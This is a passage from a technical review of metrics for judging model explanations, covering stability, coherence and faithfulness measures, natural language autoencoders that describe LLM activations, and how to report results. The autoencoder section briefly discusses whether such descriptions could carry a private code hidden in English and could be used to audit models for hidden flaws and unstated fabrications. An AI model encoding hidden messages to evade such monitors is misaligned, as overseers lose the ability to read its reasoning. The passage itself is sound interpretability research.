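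A tester who uses several references has to choose how to combine them. Taking the best match gives 0.86 and averaging gives 0.76. The best-match score rises as the tester adds annotators, because almost any set of words will eventually resemble one annotator's. A fair comparison would score each annotator against the others by the same rule, as the gaze study did with its radiologists. Herrewijnen and colleagues ask for measures that suit the task and allow for several valid explanations, but they propose no formula and ran no experiments.

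Prompts can also raise coherence scores while making explanations less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change. When the prompt told a model to find the words that looked like evidence before editing, its edits became smaller and more like human ones, but less faithful to its behaviour. The study attributes this to the structure the prompt imposed.

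Herrewijnen and colleagues think self-explanations are more useful as arguments for people to assess than as reports of how the model decided. A doctor who can independently check the evidence for and against a diagnosis could weigh it without knowing whether it influenced the model. This does not help an auditor who needs to know why the model refused a loan, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

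### Text read out of a model's activations

Another approach derives the explanation from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model for its reasons. As a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in English. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns the activation into a few short phrases. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from those phrases alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original.

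The researchers at Anthropic, who built these systems for several Claude models, report the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Šekrst and Geld report scores of about 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the squared error, so the typical distance from the true activation is still about 55% (√0.3) of what it would be without any description.

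Šekrst and Geld argue that this score shows whether a text identifies an activation, and that a text can do so without explaining it. Their example is a description saying that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation, regardless of whether the claim was true.

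*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a retrieval test by Chalnev that supports this view. Descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, were better at classifying the same activations. Choosing one item from 1,000 takes only as much information as the answers to about ten yes/no questions, which a phrase about the text's topic can easily supply.

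The readable English is also a product of training. Before the main training, the verbaliser learns from summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text, and a penalty then keeps its style close to that starting point. Fluent, sensible descriptions are therefore poor evidence that the method explains the model correctly, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave about programs that imitate human explanations. The two copies could also develop a private code that looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this with a stability test. They paraphrased the descriptions, which should destroy any code hidden in the wording, and found little evidence of one.

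They also removed single claims from the descriptions to see how much the reconstruction suffered. True claims about the input text mattered more than false ones, but false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, and the trends were noisy. The share of invented details stayed flat during training. The test covered only claims about the text, which a reader can check, and not claims about what the model was thinking. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that reconstruction is still the main criterion users of these systems apply, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the training objective does not force the descriptions to be faithful.

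Changing the activation and watching the model gives stronger evidence. When a model was about to use "rabbit" as a rhyme, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, computed the difference between the two reconstructed activations, and added it to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the description referred to something that influenced the output. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but doubt that such tests can confirm subtler descriptions, such as "the model believes it is being tested". The corresponding state might only reflect that the prompt looks artificial, and it would still respond to the same interventions. They suggest reporting the part of a description that identifies the state separately from the part that describes what the state does, and marking the second as a hypothesis until an intervention supports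 it.

Such descriptions can still be useful for finding problems. An automated auditor with access to them once found the cause of a flaw that researchers had hidden in a model, without seeing the training data that earlier tools had needed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests from similar tasks, such as finding knowledge that a model has not stated, detecting whether a hint misled it, and catching something it had made up without saying so. Scores on every test rose early in the autoencoder's training, but longer training lowered scores on some of the auditing tests. A developer who trains until reconstruction stops improving could therefore end up with descriptions that are worse for auditing.

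## Whether the metrics agree and how to report them

A developer who picks the most stable of several explanation methods usually relies on one stability metric, and another metric might have led to a different choice. Researchers can check this by scoring the same explanations with several metrics and comparing the rankings. Two metrics of the same property should rank the methods similarly. If metrics of different properties also agreed, a test of one property that is easier to run could replace a harder test of another.

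### Ten metrics on one image classifier

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) compared two stability metrics, six faithfulness metrics and two coherence metrics in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*. They adapted a ResNet50 network to Salicon, a collection of photographs with maps of where people looked, and explained its predictions for 50 photographs using seven methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. For the stability metrics, they drew 50 neighbours of each photograph, each with a total change roughly equal to turning one white pixel black. The coherence metrics compared each heatmap with the map of where people looked, one using pixel-by-pixel correlation and the other a similarity score.

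| Metrics compared | Rank correlation over the seven methods |
|---|---|
| The two stability metrics | 0.82 |
| The two coherence metrics | 0.61 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate and the faithfulness metrics | 0.04 to 0.82, average 0.49 |
| Pixel correlation and the faithfulness metrics | −0.86 to −0.29, average −0.48 |
| Similarity score and the faithfulness metrics | −0.29 to 0.29, average −0.08 |
| Stability metrics and coherence metrics | −0.50 to −0.21 |

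With only seven methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even the 0.61 between the two coherence metrics could be due to chance. Two of the correlations between coherence metrics and the other metrics are strongly negative, at −0.79 and −0.86, although Xu-Darme and colleagues describe the coherence metrics as very uncorrelated with the rest. Both involve faithfulness metrics that multiply the photograph by its heatmap and measure how the network's confidence changes. Those two faithfulness metrics rank the methods almost identically, so the two correlations are effectively one result, and results from one network and 50 photographs are weak evidence that coherence and faithfulness conflict.

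The stability metrics agree for a reason that makes the agreement less useful. One is the local Lipschitz estimate. Xu-Darme and colleagues designed the other, local surrogate stability, so that a constant explanation would not automatically get a perfect score. It treats each explanation as a slope, uses the slopes at x and x′ to predict the model's output halfway between them, and divides the gap between the two predictions by the distance from x to x′. With h = x′ − x, the gap works out as

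|½(e(x) + e(x′)) · h − (f(x′) − f(x))|

The new metric is the error in predicting the change in output from the average of the two explanations. It therefore mostly measures faithfulness, and it ranked the seven methods in the same order as two faithfulness metrics that measure a similar prediction error. In the two-input model, the step from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01) has a Lipschitz ratio of 71 but scores 0 on the new metric, because the average of the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) correctly predicts a rise of 0.01.

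Two control heatmaps showed weaknesses in other metrics. One highlighted everything except the top left corner of every photograph. It had a perfect Lipschitz estimate. It also had the best score on a faithfulness metric that hides the unimportant pixels, because almost no pixels were hidden. The other was a blob in the centre, where people tend to look. It correlated better with the viewers' maps (0.35) than five of the seven real methods did, but its similarity score was lower than all seven.

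Plain gradients fell from second to fourth place on the Lipschitz estimate when the researchers looked for neighbours that lowered the network's output instead of drawing them at random.

### Six stability metrics, three rankings

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison of 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics, of which 11 test faithfulness, 6 stability and 3 the complexity of the heatmap. The study used three kinds of data: photographs and medical images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds (objects recorded as sets of points in space). With three datasets and three networks for each kind, it produced 378,000 scores. It left out coherence metrics that need boxes drawn by experts.

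They published each method's rank on each metric. For images, these ranks give the following correlations between the stability metrics:

| | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local Lipschitz estimate** | 0.94 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| **Max-sensitivity** | | −0.26 | 0.01 |
| **Continuity** | | | −0.12 |

The continuity test here shifts the image sideways in steps. The three relative scores of Agarwal and colleagues (for input, representation and output) correlate above 0.99 with each other, so the table shows only one. The six metrics therefore produce three unrelated rankings. Integrated gradients ranked first of 17 methods on the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but between eleventh and thirteenth on the other four metrics.

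The Lipschitz estimate is max-sensitivity with each change in the explanation divided by the distance between the original input and its neighbour. With random noise on large images, that distance is nearly the same for every neighbour. Myana and colleagues changed each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in an image by a random amount of up to 0.1. The typical change per number is 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.058, so each neighbour is about 0.058 × √150,000 ≈ 22.4 from the original image. For integrated gradients on ResNet101, they report a max-sensitivity of 0.687 and a Lipschitz estimate of 0.0307, a ratio of 22.4. Reporting both metrics adds no information unless the tester searches for neighbours at different distances.

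The relative scores probably differ because they divide by the explanation's own values. A sparse heatmap, with most pixels near zero, changes little in absolute terms but can change a lot in percentage terms. In the benchmark, the four methods with the sparsest heatmaps, including integrated gradients, ranked between first and sixth on the two absolute metrics and between eleventh and fifteenth on the relative ones.

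The same conflict appears in the results of Myana and colleagues. On all six of their ImageNet networks, the method IDGI had 7 to 32 times lower max-sensitivity than Blur Integrated Gradients, a variant that starts from a blurred copy of the image. But its relative input stability was 1.2 to 2.2 times worse on every network.

Klein and colleagues found that metrics with similar formulas tend to agree, and that an explanation method can score better on a metric that works in a similar way. Occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time, ranked third on a faithfulness metric that alters whole regions, but fifteenth and sixteenth on two that remove pixels in small groups. Averaging many metrics does not remove this problem if several of them are nearly the same. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn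 from the data. It led on stability for images with an average rank of 4.2, partly because it came first on all three relative scores. If each of the three groups of metrics counted once, it would still lead, but by less, at 5.0 against 5.7 for Grad-CAM. On point clouds it ranked eighth of 14.

The benchmark also shows how much freedom testers have in choosing a metric's settings. For the Lipschitz estimate, Klein and colleagues used noise of 0.1 on ImageNet photographs and 0.0002 on retinal scans, with five neighbours per image in both cases. They adjusted settings when a metric barely distinguished between the methods.

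### Testing the metrics themselves

When two metrics rank explanation methods differently, the rankings alone cannot show which metric is better. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, point out that nobody knows the correct explanations of a neural network, so they test a metric's reliability instead of checking directly whether it measures what it should. Tiny changes to the image or the network's weights that leave the predicted class the same should barely affect the metric's scores or its ranking of explanation methods. Changes large enough to alter the predicted class should change the scores and make them worse. Each of these four requirements gives a number between 0 and 1, and the metric's overall result is their average.

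None of the ten metrics tested on ImageNet scored close to 1. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate both scored about 0.61. A dummy metric that always returned the same number would satisfy both requirements for tiny changes and neither of the others, so it would score 0.5. The pointing game scored only slightly higher, at 0.54.

Max-sensitivity kept over 90% of the methods' ranks under tiny changes. But when Hedström and colleagues scrambled the network's weights, the metric's scores changed markedly and got worse in only 2.3% of cases. Explanations of the scrambled network therefore mostly looked more stable than those of the working one. Hedström and colleagues count this against the metric, though it need not be a fault, since a scrambled network may have a very smooth output. Still, a good max-sensitivity score doesn't show that the network has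 learned anything.

The pointing game score got worse in 2.6% of cases after the same treatment. The researchers attribute this low rate to large annotated regions, which are easy to hit by chance. The rate is also low partly because the score can only get worse when a hit turns into a miss.

Faithfulness correlation, a faithfulness metric, did worse still. It compares the scores of random groups of pixels with the fall in the model's output when the tester masks them. After a tiny change, it gave a method the same rank as before about a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance with the three methods they compared. Hedström and colleagues add that a reliable metric need not be valid.

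### Three definitions of faithfulness

Researchers often check stability and coherence scores against faithfulness metrics, so disagreement among those metrics affects the checks too, as it did for the Lipschitz estimate in the Salicon study.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria (sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which was described earlier) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when the model receives only the features that the explanation selects, and comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those features are removed.

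A variant of the guarantor example shows the conflict. Suppose a loan model gives 0.6 if at least one guarantor covers the loan and 0.4 for a good income. An applicant with a good income and two such guarantors scores 1.0. Two explanations each name a single reason:

| Reason named | Fall when the model sees only this feature (lower is better) | Fall when this feature is missing (higher is better) |
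|---|---|---|
| The first guarantor | 0.4 | 0 |
| Income | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first guarantor is the better explanation by sufficiency, but income is better by comprehensiveness. Infidelity depends on which changes the tester tries. If the changes are small, scores of 0 for each guarantor and 0.4 for income are perfect. If the changes include removing both guarantors, the same scores do not account for a fall of 0.6 in the model's output.

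Shanklin and colleagues break every such criterion into three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so a tester has to justify them from the explanation's purpose. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, listing the principal reasons. They reconstruct the test implied by a bank's proposed method for choosing those reasons, and find that the lending setting supports some of the test's choices but leaves others unresolved.

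### What a stability test costs

Explaining every neighbour takes a lot of computation. In an example from Myana and colleagues, explaining 50 neighbours for each of 100 images using integrated gradients with 200 steps along its path takes 100 × 50 × 200, or one million, passes through the model. Memory can also be a limit. Klein and colleagues had to split their calculation because a steady Lipschitz estimate needed far more than the 40 gigabytes on their graphics processor.

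Myana and colleagues propose estimating the noise in the heatmaps as a cheaper substitute. This needs only the 100 original explanations, or 20,000 passes. One of their two estimators slides a small filter over the heatmap:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| −2 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |

Every row and column of the filter adds up to zero, so its output is zero wherever the heatmap is flat or rises steadily, and it responds to erratic differences between neighbouring pixels. If every pixel carries independent noise with variance σ², the filter's output has a variance of 36σ², because the squares of the nine weights add up to 36. Dividing the average squared output by 36 therefore estimates σ². The reported score is −log₁₀(σ²), so a higher score means a less noisy heatmap. The other estimator splits the heatmap into patches and separates their common structure from the remaining variation.

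They consider the estimate a meaningful substitute because it ranks methods much as their stability metrics do. On ResNet101, its ranking of six methods correlates at 0.89 with max-sensitivity but only 0.14 with relative input stability. SmoothGrad had the second-cleanest heatmaps and the worst relative stability. Dividing every score by 10 also raises the noise estimate by 2. It could be used for a first screening of methods that produce scores on the same scale.

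Myana and colleagues warn that low noise and good stability do not guarantee that an explanation is faithful or highlights the right place, and they advise testers to measure those two properties separately.

### What to report

Velmurugan and colleagues note that faithfulness results on tabular data often change when a tester adjusts the settings, so a score may reflect the test more than the explanation. The same is true of stability. A reader can judge a stability score only if the report gives the neighbourhood, the rule for discarding neighbours with a different prediction, the distance measure used to compare explanations, and the summary statistic. Adding a second stability metric is useful if its formula differs substantially from the first.

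Stability and coherence scores should be compared with the scores of control explanations. A constant explanation shows how well a method can do while ignoring the input. A random explanation shows the score for no information, but only if its numbers are redrawn for each input, because a fixed random heatmap is another constant explanation. For images, an edge detector is a useful third control because its output depends on the image but not on the model. Coherence scores also need the agreement between experts as a ceiling, and both kinds of score should be reported alongside a faithfulness test.

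Here is an illustrative report for an imaginary network that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. All the entries and numbers are invented.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Cases | 200 test X-rays with a pneumothorax that the network detected; false alarms and missed cases in a separate table |
| Explanation | Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer, rescaled to length 1; repeated runs give identical heatmaps |
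| Neighbourhood | 50 random neighbours per X-ray, no pixel changed by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Prediction filter | Same label, and a probability within 0.05 of the original; 96% of neighbours pass |
| Distance | Euclidean distance; also the share of the top 10% of pixels that stay in the top 10% |
| Summary statistic | The worst neighbour for each X-ray, then the median over X-rays |
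| Coherence | Mean IoU between the top 10% of pixels and radiologist A's outline, which covers 8% of the image on average |
| Expert agreement | Mean IoU between the outlines of radiologists A and B |
| Faithfulness | Mean fall in the predicted probability after blurring the top 10% of pixels |

| Explanation | Distance (lower is better) | Top pixels kept | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
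| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 86% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Constant: the average heatmap for every X-ray | 0 | 100% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Random: new numbers every time | 0.71 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Edge detector | 0.11 | 91% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Radiologist B | | | 0.58 | |

In this example, Grad-CAM is less stable than two controls that use no information about the network, so its stability score is not a reason to choose it. The last two columns do support choosing it. Grad-CAM matches radiologist A's outlines better than any control does, though only about half as well as radiologist B does, and blurring the pixels it highlights lowers the network's confidence far more than blurring the pixels the controls highlight. If confidence had fallen by 0.08, as it did for the average heatmap, the report would contain no evidence that the heatmaps describe this network, even if the other columns were unchanged.
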